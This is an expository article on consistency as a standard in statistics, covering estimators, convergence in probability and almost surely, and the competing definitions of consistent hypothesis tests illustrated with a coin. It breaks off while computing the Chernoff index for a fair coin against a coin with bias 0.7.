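# Convergence to the truth as a standard for statistical inference: consistency of hypothesis tests and model selection

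## What does it mean for a statistical method to converge to the truth?

In statistics, a method is consistent if its probability of giving the true answer, or an answer within any chosen distance of the truth, approaches 1 as the sample grows without limit. The definition differs somewhat for estimates of an unknown quantity, tests of a hypothesis and methods for choosing among models. Frequentist statisticians, who judge a method by how often it would go wrong over repeated samples, generally treat consistency as a minimum qualification, as the philosopher Lin notes in *Convergence to the Truth* (2024). Consistency doesn't guarantee that a method is good, but without it a method will, in at least some possible states of the world, keep a real chance of error however much data arrives.

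### One coin, two questions

A statistical problem has a question with rival answers, a kind of data that bears on the question, and background assumptions that the inquirer takes for granted while working on it. *Unified Inductive Logic* (Lin 2024) adds a fourth component, a measure of how far off an answer is.

Suppose somebody tosses a coin repeatedly and records the results. The coin's bias, θ, is the probability of heads on a toss. A test is a method for deciding whether the coin is fair (θ = 0.5), and its answer, yes or no, is either right or wrong. An estimator is a method for finding θ itself from the same data and background assumptions, and every number from 0 to 1 is a possible answer. An estimate of 0.61 for a coin with bias 0.6 is wrong, but it is far better than an estimate of 0.9, so the natural measure of error is distance from the true bias. Insisting on exactness would be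 hopeless for the obvious estimator, the observed frequency of heads. After n tosses it is a fraction with denominator n, so it can never equal an irrational bias such as 1/√2.

Statisticians usually assume that the tosses are independent and identically distributed, or IID. "Identically distributed" means that θ stays the same from toss to toss. "Independent" means that the results of some tosses do not alter the probabilities for the others. θ then determines the probability of every sample, since a particular sequence with h heads in n tosses has probability θ^h × (1 − θ)^(n − h). Each complete assignment of probabilities to samples is called a possible distribution, or possible world. The parameter space is the set of distributions that the background assumptions allow. For the coin, it is the interval from 0 to 1. If we know that the coin came from a box holding only fair coins and coins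 with bias 0.7, the parameter space has just two members, which makes the inference problem much easier.

Convergence to the truth depends on the assumptions. Suppose a coin's first toss is fair and every later toss repeats it. Each toss has probability 0.5 of heads, so the tosses are identically distributed. But they are not independent. Because later tosses only repeat the first, they add no information, and the observed frequency of heads is always 0 or 1. Any guarantee of convergence is therefore relative to a parameter space and does not apply if the true distribution lies outside it.

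### The errors of a test

To test whether the coin is fair, a statistician takes θ = 0.5 as the null hypothesis, the one that the test may reject. The alternative hypothesis, θ ≠ 0.5, is true when the null is false. A type I error is rejecting a true null, and a type II error is failing to reject a false one. The power of the test under a given distribution in the alternative is the probability that it rejects the null if that distribution is the true one, so the probability of a type II error is 1 minus the power.

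The level of a test is an upper bound on the probability of a type I error. In the definition in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Consistent test*, the bound holds for every null distribution and every sample size. The null hypothesis "θ = 0.5" has only one null distribution, but "θ is at most 0.5" would have infinitely many, and the bound would have to hold for each.

Suppose we toss a coin 100 times and reject the hypothesis that it is fair if heads come up 39 times or fewer, or 61 times or more. We would reject a fair coin about 3.5% of the time, so at this sample size the test stays within a 5% level. If the probability of heads is 0.7, the power is about 98%. At 0.6 it is about 46%, and at 0.51 only about 4%, barely above the rejection rate for a fair coin. The power thus depends on which distribution in the alternative is true, and it can be very low close to the null. The standards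 of convergence for tests concern what happens to the two error probabilities as the sample grows.

### The law of large numbers

More tosses help because of the law of large numbers. Jacob Bernoulli proved the first version, which appeared in 1713, eight years after his death. Write f for the observed frequency of heads in n tosses and e for any margin of error greater than 0. Then, whatever the bias θ,

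P(|f − θ| < e) ≥ 1 − 1/(4ne²).

To prove the bound, we score heads as 1 and tails as 0. The variance of one toss, a measure of its spread around the mean, is θ(1 − θ). The frequency of heads is the average of n independent tosses, so its variance is θ(1 − θ)/n. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that a quantity lies at least e away from its mean by its variance divided by e², which is θ(1 − θ)/(ne²) for the frequency. We don't know θ, but θ(1 − θ) is at most 1/4, its value for a fair coin, and substituting 1/4 gives the bound.

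With n = 100 and e = 0.1, the term 4ne² equals 4, so the frequency lies within 0.1 of the true bias with probability at least 0.75. With n = 10,000 and the same e, 4ne² equals 400 and the probability is at least 0.9975. These bounds are conservative. For a fair coin, the actual probability is about 0.94 at 100 tosses, and at 10,000 tosses the chance of being off by 0.1 or more is below one in 10^80.

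The same formula shows that n ≥ 1/(4e²δ) tosses are enough to keep the chance of a miss at or below δ. For a 5% chance of a miss, 500 tosses are enough with a margin of 0.1. Reducing the margin to 0.01 raises that number a hundredfold, to 50,000.

Bernoulli's own bound was different from this one, although statisticians often attach his name to it. Seneta (2013), in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*, traces the inequality behind the short proof to Bienaymé and Chebyshev in the nineteenth century. Bernoulli's theorem was already a limit theorem that also gave a sufficient sample size. In one of his examples, the true proportion is 0.6, the margin is 0.02, and the odds in favour of landing inside the margin should be at least 1,000 to 1. Bernoulli's formula gives a little over 25,500 trials, while a bound that Chebyshev published in 1846 gives 12,242, by Seneta's calculation.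 The simple bound above gives about 625,000, but θ does not appear on its right-hand side, so somebody who has no idea of the bias can use it. Bernoulli cared about that situation because he wanted to learn an unknown probability from repeated trials.

### Convergence in probability and almost sure convergence

Let T be any estimator, and write Tₙ for its estimate from the first n tosses. The estimates converge in probability to θ if, for every margin e > 0,

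P(|Tₙ − θ| ≥ e) → 0 as n → ∞.

They converge almost surely to θ if

P(Tₙ → θ as n → ∞) = 1.

The probability in the two lines applies to different things. In convergence in probability, it applies to one sample size at a time: the chance that the estimate misses the truth by more than a given margin must approach 0 as n grows. In almost sure convergence, it applies to the whole endless run of tosses: with probability 1, for every margin, the estimate eventually stays within that margin of the truth. Almost sure convergence implies convergence in probability, but not the other way around.

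A faulty computer makes the gap visible. Suppose a program reports the frequency of heads after each toss, except that at toss n it has a probability of 1/n of printing the number 9 instead, independently of everything else. The chance of a bad report at toss n is at most 1/(4ne²) + 1/n, which goes to 0, so the reports converge in probability to θ. Now look at the stretch from toss N + 1 to toss 2N. The chance that the program prints no 9 in that stretch is

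N/(N + 1) × (N + 1)/(N + 2) × … × (2N − 1)/2N = 1/2.

Each time the sample doubles, there is thus an even chance of at least one more 9. The sample keeps doubling without end, so with probability 1 the faults recur forever and the reports never settle. If the chance of a fault at toss n were 1/n² instead, the expected number of faults after toss N would be less than 1/N, so with probability 1 the faults would eventually stop.

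Without the faulty program, the frequency of heads does converge almost surely. This is the strong law of large numbers; Bernoulli's theorem is the weak law, which gives convergence in probability. The weaker property is enough for someone who will take only one sample of fixed size, but someone who watches a running estimate and may act on it at any moment has reason to want almost sure convergence.

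The guarantee has to be that a test converges to the truth "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. A fair coin can land heads every time, and Lin, like classical statistics, counts such runs as possible. They have probability 0, but the background assumptions do not exclude them. A fair coin and a biased coin could also produce the same endless run, such as heads and tails in strict alternation, so no test of fairness can be right on every run the assumptions allow.

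### Consistency of an estimator

An estimator is consistent if, whichever distribution in the parameter space is the true one, the probability that the estimate lies within any given distance of the true value tends to 1 as the sample grows. This is convergence in probability; if the estimate converges almost surely, statisticians call the estimator strongly consistent. By the law of large numbers, the observed frequency of heads is a consistent estimator of the coin's bias θ. So is (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of heads in n tosses, which pulls the frequency slightly towards one half. An estimator that uses only the first toss is inconsistent, because its chance of being close to θ is the same after a million tosses as after one. But the rule "answer 0.9 until the millionth toss, and report the frequency from then on" is consistent. Much of the dispute about the value of consistency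 starts from the fact that it does not constrain an estimator's behaviour at any particular sample size.

Statistical consistency is a property of a method relative to a parameter space. It is unrelated to consistency in logic, where a set of statements is consistent if it involves no contradiction. A consistent estimator may give 0.48 after one sample and 0.53 after the next, and two consistent estimators may give different estimates from the same sample. An estimator that always returns 0.9 never gives conflicting estimates, but it is statistically inconsistent unless the assumptions already guarantee that θ is 0.9.

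### Pointwise and uniform convergence

How large a sample is large enough may depend on which distribution is true, and whether it does comes down to the order of two phrases. An estimator converges pointwise if:

For every margin e > 0, every δ > 0 and every θ in the parameter space, there is a sample size N such that, for all n ≥ N, P_θ(|Tₙ − θ| < e) > 1 − δ.

It converges uniformly if:

An estimator Tₙ of θ is uniformly consistent if, for every margin e > 0 and every δ > 0, there is a sample size N such that, for every θ in the parameter space and all n ≥ N, P_θ(|Tₙ − θ| < e) > 1 − δ.

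Here P_θ is the probability when the bias is θ. The only change is that "there is a sample size N" now comes before "for every θ", which Lin describes as a swap of quantifiers. The same swap turns "for every lock there is a key that opens it" into "there is a key that opens every lock". Estimation consistency, as defined above, is pointwise.

The frequency of heads also meets the uniform standard. Any N above 1/(4e²δ) is large enough, and because θ does not appear in that expression, the same N works for every coin. This uniformity is the benefit of using the crude bound, which requires many extra tosses.

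Testing whether the coin is fair is different, because no sample size gives high power against every unfair coin. At a 5% level, the standard two-sided test needs about 260 tosses to reach 90% power against a bias of 0.6, about 26,000 against 0.51, and about 2.6 million against 0.501. For each unfair coin some sample size is large enough, so the power tends to 1 pointwise, but there is always another bias closer to one half that needs more tosses. Every other test at the same level has this limitation. At any fixed n, the probability that a test rejects is a sum of terms of the form θ^h × (1 − θ)^(n − h), so it changes continuously with θ. When θ is very close to 0.5, this probability must therefore be close to its value at 0.5, which the level keeps small.

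Someone who has a uniform guarantee and can work out N can choose the sample size before the first toss. With only a pointwise guarantee, they know that a sufficient sample size exists, but it may depend on what they are trying to find out.

### Peirce and Fisher

The American philosopher C. S. Peirce used convergence as a standard for judging inferences well before statisticians had a name for it. In *The Probability of Induction* (1878), he considered drawing balls from an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls, replacing each ball after noting its colour. Small samples estimate the proportion poorly. If one ball in three is white, the proportion in a sample of four draws will be 1/4 in 32 cases out of 81 and 1/2 in 24, and it can never be the true 1/3. Peirce gave a table of errors for larger samples. For a true proportion p and s draws, the error is within 1.821 × √(2p(1 − p)/s)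 99 times out of 100. With p = 1/2, this bound is about 0.13 for 100 draws and about 0.013 for 10,000.

Lin reads this as an early use of estimation consistency to evaluate a method of inference, and finds it unclear whether Peirce influenced the statisticians of his time. Peirce used the idea to justify induction.

The word "consistency" came from the statistician R. A. Fisher, whose first definition involved no limit. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, called a statistic consistent if it equals the required parameter when calculated from the whole population. This population was hypothetical and infinite, and the actual data were a random sample from it. For the coin, it would be an endless supply of tosses in which the frequency of heads is θ. Three years later Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, explained the idea through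 growing samples, which is closer to the modern definition. As the sample grows without limit, a statistic will usually tend to some fixed value. A statistic that tends to the wrong value is inconsistent, and Fisher placed it "outside the pale of decent usage" unless the error is minute.

Fisher did not think consistency was enough. In the 1922 paper he complained that it was often the only criterion people applied, and he gave a case where it does not settle which method to use. To estimate the standard deviation of a normal distribution (the bell curve), one can use either the average absolute deviation from the mean or the average squared deviation. Both give the correct value when applied to the whole population, but the first needs about 14% more observations to be as accurate as the second.

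## Which standards of convergence apply to hypothesis tests?

A test here means a rule for every sample size, since a rule for 100 observations alone has no limiting behaviour. Rₙ(P) is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis after n observations when P is the true distribution. It is the type I error probability if P belongs to the null, and the power if P belongs to the alternative.

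### Low asymptotic significance, consistency in power and Chernoff-consistency

Fix a small number α, such as 5%. A test has low asymptotic significance if:

For every P in the null, lim sup Rₙ(P) ≤ α as n → ∞.

This means that, whichever null distribution is true, the probability of a type I error eventually stays below α plus any positive margin, however small. The definition uses the limit superior (lim sup) rather than an ordinary limit because the error probability may not converge. The number of heads is always whole, so a test of fairness with a target of 5% usually has a type I error probability that differs from 5% by an amount that varies with n. For example, the probability was 3.5% in the earlier test with 100 tosses.

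A test is consistent in power if:

For every P in the alternative, Rₙ(P) → 1 as n → ∞.

This means the test will almost certainly detect any given departure from the null once the sample is large enough. Lehmann and Romano use nearly the same terms in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses* ("pointwise asymptotically level α" and "pointwise consistent in power"). They regard consistency in power as a weak condition that reasonable tests should meet. Some statisticians call a test with both properties asymptotically correct.

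Chernoff-consistency, named after the statistician Herman Chernoff, puts 0 in the place of α:

For every P in the null, Rₙ(P) → 0, and for every P in the alternative, Rₙ(P) → 1.

In words, the probability of the right answer tends to 1 whichever distribution is true. Philosophers have reached the same standard in a different way. Lin starts from the definition of a consistent estimator and replaces its requirement of closeness to the truth with a requirement of the exact truth. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, call a method that meets the standard a "solution in chance", and their definition also covers questions with more than two answers.

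A useless test can meet a standard for type I error alone or for power alone. The test that always rejects has power 1 at every sample size, so it is consistent in power, but it is wrong whenever the null is true. The test that never rejects makes no type I errors but has no power. A test that ignores the data and rejects at random with probability 5% meets a 5% level at every sample size, but its power is also 5% against every alternative. For any test that ignores the data, the probabilities of type I and type II errors add up to 1. *On Consistent Hypothesis Testing* (Ermakov, 2014) takes this as the baseline, so a test has used information in the data only if the sum is below 1.

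Many textbooks and reference works require only that a test's power tend to 1 for the test to be called "consistent". The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, for instance, defines consistency this way for tests of a fixed level. Such a test can reject a true null 5% of the time however large the sample, whereas the probability that a consistent estimator misses the truth by a fixed margin must tend to 0.

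Low asymptotic significance is also much weaker than a level at every sample size, because it is only a pointwise standard. Lehmann and Romano give an example with exponentially distributed observations, such as the lifetimes of components that fail at a constant rate. The null hypothesis allows any mean lifetime θ > 0. Their test rejects if every one of the n observations exceeds 1, and otherwise rejects with probability α at random. All n observations exceed 1 with probability exp(−n/θ), so

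Rₙ(θ) = α + (1 − α) × exp(−n/θ).

For each θ, the probability of a false rejection tends to α as the sample size grows. But with α = 5% and 100 observations, it is about 40% if the mean is 100 and about 99% if the mean is 10,000. At every sample size, there are null distributions for which it is as close to 1 as one likes.

### A Chernoff-consistent test of a fair coin

Let f be the frequency of heads in n tosses. Lin uses the following rule to show that Chernoff-consistency is achievable for the question whether a coin is fair:

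Answer "fair" if |f − 0.5| < n^(−1/4), and reject fairness otherwise.

The proof needs only the bound from the law of large numbers, which is that the frequency differs from the true bias θ by e or more with probability at most 1/(4ne²).

If the coin is fair, the rule errs only when f differs from 0.5 by at least n^(−1/4). With e = n^(−1/4), ne² equals √n, so the probability of a type I error is at most 1/(4√n), which tends to 0.

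Now suppose the coin is unfair, and let d be the distance between θ and 0.5. Once n exceeds 16/d⁴, the cut-off n^(−1/4) is less than d/2. If f is then within n^(−1/4) of θ, its distance from 0.5 is at least d − n^(−1/4), which is more than n^(−1/4), so the rule correctly rejects. By the same bound, f is that close to θ with probability at least 1 − 1/(4√n), so the probability of a type II error also tends to 0.

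The bound on the type I error holds from the first toss, but the bound on the type II error holds only from a sample size that depends on the coin. That size is 160,000 tosses for a bias of 0.6 and 1.6 billion for a bias of 0.51. The proof overstates how many tosses are needed, but the rule is still slow. Its power reaches about one half when the cut-off falls to d, the distance of the bias from 0.5. This happens at n = 1/d⁴, which is 10,000 tosses for a bias of 0.6 and 100 million for 0.51. The usual 5% test has 90% power against these biases after about 260 and 26,000 tosses, respectively. With 100 tosses the cut-off is 0.316, so the rule rejects fairness only if there are at most 18 heads or at least 82. Its power against a bias of 0.7 is then below 1%, compared with 98% for the test described earlier.

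Chernoff-consistency treats the null and the alternative alike. If we exchange the two hypotheses, the same rule is a Chernoff-consistent test of the null hypothesis that the coin is *unfair*, so it also has low asymptotic significance for that null. But after 10,000 tosses of a coin with bias 0.51, it will almost certainly reject "unfair", which is true. If a test of "unfair" keeps a 5% level at every sample size, it also rejects "unfair" at most 5% of the time when the coin is fair, because the probability of rejection changes continuously with the bias. Genin and Kelly express this asymmetry between the two hypotheses by calling the hypothesis of a fair coin refutable but not verifiable.

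### Which cut-offs work

There is nothing special about n^(−1/4). Let the rule reject fairness when |f − 0.5| ≥ cₙ, where the cut-off cₙ may depend on n in any way. The rule is Chernoff-consistent if

cₙ → 0 and cₙ√n → ∞.

For a fair coin, the probability of error is at most 1/(4ncₙ²), which tends to 0 because cₙ√n grows without limit. For a coin whose θ differs from 1/2 by d, cₙ eventually drops below d/2. From then on, the rule can err only if f differs from θ by more than d/2. The probability of that is at most 1/(nd²), which also tends to 0.

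Both conditions are necessary for a rule of this form. If cₙ does not tend to 0, it exceeds some fixed number δ > 0 at infinitely many sample sizes. When those sample sizes are large, the rule almost always accepts an unfair coin as fair if its bias is within δ/2 of one half. If cₙ√n does not tend to infinity, it stays below some bound B at infinitely many sample sizes. For a fair coin, 2√n(f − 0.5) approximately follows the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The probability of a false rejection at those sample sizes is therefore at least roughly the probability that a standard normal variable lies more than 2B from 0, which is positive and does not depend on n.

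The cut-off thus has to shrink, but more slowly than 1/√n, which is the scale of the random variation in f. There is a lot of room between the two limits. The cut-off √(log n/n), with the natural logarithm, only just exceeds the scale of the random variation:

| Tosses | 5% test, 0.98/√n | √(log n/n) | n^(−1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.215 | 0.316 |
| 10,000 | 0.0098 | 0.030 | 0.100 |
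| 1,000,000 | 0.00098 | 0.0037 | 0.032 |

With 10,000 tosses and a bias of 0.6, the n^(−1/4) rule has about an even chance of rejecting, while the rule with the cut-off √(log n/n) is almost certain to reject. Anyone with 10,000 tosses would have a strong preference between the two rules, but both are Chernoff-consistent, so that standard does not distinguish between them.

### The usual 5% test

The usual two-sided 5% test has the cut-off cₙ = 0.98/√n, where 0.98 is half of 1.96, the distance from 0 that a standard normal quantity exceeds 5% of the time. This cut-off tends to 0, so the test is consistent in power. But cₙ√n stays at 0.98, so the probability of rejecting a fair coin tends to 5% rather than 0. The test therefore has low asymptotic significance, with α = 5%, but isn't Chernoff-consistent. If many people each toss a fair coin a million times and apply the test, about one in twenty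 will conclude that the coin is unfair, and a billion tosses each would not change that proportion.

If the null hypothesis is one-sided, the limiting type I error probability is 5% only at its boundary. Suppose we want to know whether the bias is at most 0.5, and reject this when f exceeds 0.5 + 0.82/√n. For a bias of exactly 0.5, the type I error probability tends to 5%. For a bias of 0.49, it is about 3% after 100 tosses and about 0.01% after 10,000, and it tends to 0 for every bias below 0.5. The test therefore fails to be Chernoff-consistent only because the bias might be exactly 0.5. If we could rule out that value in advance, the same test would be Chernoff-consistent. At each sample size, though, the type I error probability would still be near 5% for biases just below 0.5.

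*Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) notes that any reasonable test with power tending to 1 and an adjustable level becomes Chernoff-consistent if the level tends to 0 as n grows. But if the level falls too fast, the power may no longer tend to 1. Suppose someone tests whether a coin is fair at level 1/3ⁿ, where n is the number of tosses. If the coin is fair, every particular sequence of n tosses has probability 1/2ⁿ. A non-randomized test that rejects on even one sequence therefore has a type I error probability of at least 1/2ⁿ, which is more than the level allows. So the test can never reject, and its power is 0 at every sample size.

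A level of 1/n falls slowly enough. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which for coin tosses gives

P(|f − θ| ≥ e) ≤ 2 × exp(−2ne²).

If we set the right-hand side equal to 1/n and solve for e, we get the cut-off √(log(2n)/(2n)), which meets both conditions. A shrinking level reduces the test's power, and whether it is worth that loss is a separate question.

### Almost sure and uniform versions

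The almost sure version of Chernoff-consistency, often called strong consistency, requires a test to give the wrong answer at only finitely many sample sizes, with probability 1. Ermakov calls such tests "discernible". Strong consistency implies Chernoff-consistency, but a Chernoff-consistent test may keep making mistakes forever, at ever longer intervals.

The n^(−1/4) rule meets the almost sure standard. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it errs on a fair coin after n tosses is at most 2 × exp(−2√n). The sum of these bounds over all n is finite, so the expected number of sample sizes with a wrong answer is also finite. With probability 1, then, the wrong answers eventually stop. The same bound holds for any unfair coin once n exceeds 16/d⁴.

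With probability 1, the usual 5% test rejects a fair coin at infinitely many sample sizes. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the frequency of heads strays over an endless run. Someone who repeats the test after every toss will therefore eventually reject fairness, even if the coin is fair. A Chernoff-consistent test can have the same defect. With the cut-off ½√(log log n/n), both error probabilities tend to 0 at every fixed bias, but the test almost surely rejects a fair coin infinitely often.

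*Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) uses the term *asymmetric consistency* for a mixed standard that bounds the type I error probability by α at every sample size and requires that, with probability 1, type II errors occur only finitely often. Genin and Kelly define a stricter standard, in which the type I error probabilities at all sample sizes must add up to at most α. The chance of ever rejecting a true null is then at most α, however often the inquirer looks at the data. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, this standard is achievable for every α above 0 if some test has a level below 1 at every sample size and power tending to 1.

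The uniform version concerns the least favourable distributions:

The largest type I error probability over the null and the largest type II error probability over the alternative both tend to 0.

If there is no largest value, the supremum takes its place. For the reason given earlier, no test can meet this standard for a fair coin against every unfair coin. A test can meet it when there is a gap in the parameter space. For example, if the coin's bias can only be 0.5 or 0.7, we can reject fairness when f exceeds 0.6. Each error then requires f to miss the true bias by at least 0.1 in one direction, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of that by exp(−0.02n), which is less than one in 20,000 for 500 tosses.

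One can also require uniformity over the null alone. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* calls a test *strongly* Chernoff-consistent if its largest type I error probability tends to 0 and its power tends to 1 pointwise. "Strong" then has nothing to do with almost sure convergence. For Ermakov, such a test is simply "consistent". The vocabulary is confusing enough to need a table:

| Source | Term | Type I error | Type II error |
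|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia of Mathematics | consistent | at most α at every n | probability tends to 0 for each alternative |
| Ermakov | pointwise consistent (Chernoff-consistent) | probability tends to 0 for each null distribution | probability tends to 0 for each alternative |
| Ermakov | consistent | largest probability tends to 0 | probability tends to 0 for each alternative |
| *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* | strongly Chernoff-consistent | largest probability tends to 0 | probability tends to 0 for each alternative |
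| Ermakov | uniformly consistent | largest probability tends to 0 | largest probability tends to 0 |
| Ermakov | discernible, or strong consistent | almost surely finitely many | almost surely finitely many |
| *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* | asymmetrically consistent | at most α at every n | almost surely finitely many |

### Turning a 5% test into a Chernoff-consistent one

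Chernoff-consistency is a stronger standard than low asymptotic significance with consistency in power, since the usual 5% test meets only the weaker one. But for independent and identically distributed data, any problem that has a test meeting the weaker standard also has one meeting the stronger standard.

A Chernoff-consistent test already has low asymptotic significance for every α, so one direction is immediate. For the other direction, suppose a test's type I error probability has a limit superior of at most α under each null distribution, where α < 1, and its power tends to 1 under each alternative. We build a new test from it as follows.

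1. Let m be √n rounded down to a whole number. Divide the data into m blocks of m observations each and discard the few that remain.
2. Apply the old test, in its version for m observations, to every block separately.
3. Choose a threshold t strictly between α and 1, the same for all n. Reject the null if the share of rejecting blocks exceeds t.

The blocks are independent and each rejects with the same probability q = Rₘ(P), so the share of rejecting blocks behaves like the frequency of heads in m tosses of a coin with bias q. Hoeffding's one-sided inequality gives an upper bound of exp(−2mg²) on the probability that this share exceeds q by g or more, and the same bound on the probability that it falls short of q by g or more.

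If P is in the null, q will eventually be below the midpoint between α and t. To reject wrongly, the share must then exceed q by at least (t − α)/2, which has probability at most

exp(−m(t − α)²/2).

If P is in the alternative, q tends to 1 and will eventually be above the midpoint between t and 1. To miss the alternative, the share must fall short of q by at least (1 − t)/2, which has probability at most

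exp(−m(1 − t)²/2).

Since m grows with n, both bounds tend to 0, and the new test is Chernoff-consistent. With α = 5% and t = 1/2, both bounds are below exp(−m/10), or about 0.00005 for 100 blocks. But the bounds apply only once the blocks are long enough for q to be on the right side of the threshold, and the length required depends on P.

The new test also meets the almost sure standard, because the bounds again have a finite sum over all n. Ermakov proves that, for independent and identically distributed data, any problem with a Chernoff-consistent test also has a test that almost surely makes only finitely many errors. So although low asymptotic significance with consistency in power, Chernoff-consistency and its almost sure version are different standards for a particular test, for such data a problem that has a test meeting one of them also has tests meeting the other two. The fair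 coin example shows that this equivalence does not extend to uniform consistency.

The blocks have to get longer because no single length is enough for every alternative. When one length k does separate the hypotheses, meaning that the old test on k observations rejects with probability at most a under every null distribution and at least b > a under every alternative, blocks of length k are enough. With a threshold halfway between a and b, both error probabilities are at most exp(−r(b − a)²/2), where r is the number of blocks, whichever distribution is true. Ermakov reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. If some test at some sample size keeps the sum of the two error probabilities below 1 by a fixed margin for every pair of a null distribution and an alternative, then there are tests whose largest error probabilities fall exponentially with n.

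### What the conversion costs

The block vote can be used to prove that a test exists, but as a practical method it can waste most of the data. Suppose we have n = 10,000 normally distributed measurements with a known standard deviation and a true mean of 0.1 standard deviations. The null hypothesis is that the mean is at most 0, and the old test is the one-sided 5% z-test, which rejects when the sample mean times √n, divided by the standard deviation, exceeds 1.645.

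On the full sample, the test statistic has mean √10,000 × 0.1 = 10 and standard deviation 1. It falls below 1.645 with probability less than one in 10^15, so the full-sample test almost always detects the effect. The block vote uses 100 blocks of 100. In each block the statistic has mean √100 × 0.1 = 1 and exceeds 1.645 with probability about 0.26, so we expect about 26 blocks to reject. With a threshold of one half, the vote rejects only if at least 51 blocks do. The probability of that is less than one in a million, so the vote almost always misses the effect.

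A block has a 50% chance of detecting this effect when it contains about 271 measurements. With 271 blocks of that length, the majority vote needs over 73,000 measurements to roughly match the power of the original test with 271. The loss has the same form as for the n^(−1/4) rule. The vote can detect an effect of d standard deviations only when d exceeds about 1.645 × n^(−1/4).

Much of this loss comes from making the type I error probability far smaller than necessary. When the mean is exactly 0, each block's test rejects with probability 5%, and the chance that more than half of 100 blocks do so is below one in 10^37. A full-sample test with an equally tiny type I error probability would also miss the effect of 0.1 nearly every time. Fewer, longer blocks are a much better compromise. With 10 blocks of 1,000 measurements, each block has a power of about 0.94, and a majority vote detects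 the effect about 99.98% of the time, with a false rejection rate of about three in a million at a mean of 0. The proof works for any division in which the number of blocks and their length both grow without limit, not just for √n blocks.

The proof requires independent blocks, and without independence the equivalence can fail. One counterexample is a machine that draws a 0 or a 1 once and then prints that digit forever. Under the null hypothesis it draws a 1 with probability 5%, and under the alternative it always draws a 1. The test that rejects on seeing a 1 has a type I error probability of 5% and a power of 1 at every sample size. A block vote doesn't improve on it, because every block contains the same digit and so votes the same way. No other test can be Chernoff-consistent either. For its power to tend to 1, a test must reject on an unbroken record of 1s with probability tending to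 1. The machine produces that record with probability 5% under the null, so the test's type I error probability can't tend to 0.

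## Should the chance of a false rejection shrink as data accumulate?

The usual 5% test wrongly rejects the hypothesis that a coin is fair about one time in twenty, however large the sample. Lowering the level toward zero as the sample grows makes this error increasingly rare, but it also makes a slightly unfair coin harder to detect. For independent and identically distributed data, any problem that has a test with a fixed level also has one with a shrinking level, and vice versa, so the dispute is over which to use.

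### What a lower level costs

Suppose a coin has bias 0.52 and we toss it 10,000 times. The table compares five two-sided rules for deciding whether it is fair.

| Rule | Chance of rejecting a fair coin | Chance of rejecting a bias of 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level | 5% | 98% |
| 0.5% level | 0.5% | 88% |
| Level 1/n | 0.01% | 54% |
| Cut-off √(log n/n) | about one in a billion | 2% |
| Cut-off n^(−1/4) | below one in 10^80 | below one in 10^50 |

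Only the last three rules are Chernoff-consistent. In 2018, a group of more than eighty researchers proposed the 0.5% level as a new standard for significance. It makes false rejections ten times rarer than the 5% level does, but their rate still never falls below one in 200.

With a sensible choice of rule, the drawback of a shrinking level is that the test takes longer to detect a bias. For 90% power against a bias of 0.52, the 5% test needs about 6,600 tosses and the test with level 1/n needs about 17,600. Against a bias of 0.501, they need 2.6 million and 11 million. The n^(−1/4) rule makes Chernoff-consistency look worse than it is, because it pushes the type I error far lower than anybody needs.

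The standard reason for fixing the level first is that a false rejection is the more serious error. E. L. Lehmann (1958), in *Significance Level and Power*, pointed out that in large samples this is a reason not to keep the level fixed. With 500 tosses, a one-sided 5% test of a fair coin against one that lands heads 70% of the time misses the biased coin less than once in a trillion times, but it still rejects the fair coin 5% of the time. Someone who thinks false rejections are worse has no reason to accept so many more of them than misses.

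The point holds for any fixed judgment of how much worse false rejections are. Suppose a false rejection is w times as bad as missing a bias of 0.7. The weighted sum of the two error probabilities is then at least 0.05w for the 5% test at every sample size, but it tends to 0 for a test whose error probabilities both tend to 0.

Lehmann suggested choosing an alternative that is important to detect and making the type II error probability there a fixed multiple k of the type I error probability. With k = 9, a test at the 1% level has a power of 91%, and a test at the 0.5% level has a power of 95.5%. For a one-sided test of whether a coin is fair, against a bias of 0.52, the same k gives a level of about 6.6% with 1,000 tosses, 0.7% with 10,000 and 0.001% with 40,000. Lehmann offered this as a convenient rule of thumb and did not think it suited every occasion.

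As n grows, the cut-off of this test settles at about 0.51, halfway between the two biases, so the test will almost always accept a coin with bias 0.505 as fair. To be consistent in power against every bias above one half, the test must be designed to detect alternatives ever closer to one half as the data accumulate.

The fixed level also has a reasonable defence, because researchers often choose the sample size to suit the effect they are looking for. A study designed to detect a bias of 0.51 needs about a hundred times as many tosses as one designed to detect 0.6, because the effect is smaller. Even with the extra tosses, its two hypotheses are no easier to tell apart than the other study's, so a researcher who weighs the two kinds of error the same way in both studies would choose the same level. Lehmann's objection applies when the sample grows but the smallest effect of interest stays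 the same, as may happen with a large data set that nobody designed for the question.

### Letting both errors fall together

Herman Chernoff's 1952 approach compares tests in a way that gives neither hypothesis priority. Li, Liu and Ying (2016), in *Chernoff Index for Cox Test of Separate Parametric Families*, review it for two simple hypotheses, meaning that each contains a single distribution. Let g(x) and h(x) be the probabilities of one observation under the null and the alternative. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the whole sample under h divided by its probability under g, and the test rejects the null when this ratio exceeds 1. Both error probabilities then fall exponentially, roughly as exp(−ρn), at the same rate

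ρ = max over z between 0 and 1 of −log Σ g(x)^(1−z) h(x)^z.

For continuous data an integral replaces the sum. The rate ρ is known as the Chernoff index.

We can prove that the errors fall at least this fast using the likelihood ratio, L, and the sum in the formula, M. If L exceeds 1, so does L^z for any z above 0. A non-negative quantity exceeds 1 with probability at most equal to its mean. The mean of L^z under the null is Mⁿ because the observations are independent, so the type I error is at most Mⁿ. The same argument with L^(z−1) gives the same bound for the type II error. Choosing the z that minimizes M makes both bounds exp(−ρn). By Chernoff's theorem, no test can make the larger of the two errors fall at a faster exponential rate.

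Take a fair coin as the null and a coin with bias 0.7 as the alternative. The sum is then

M = ½(1.4^z + 0.6^z),

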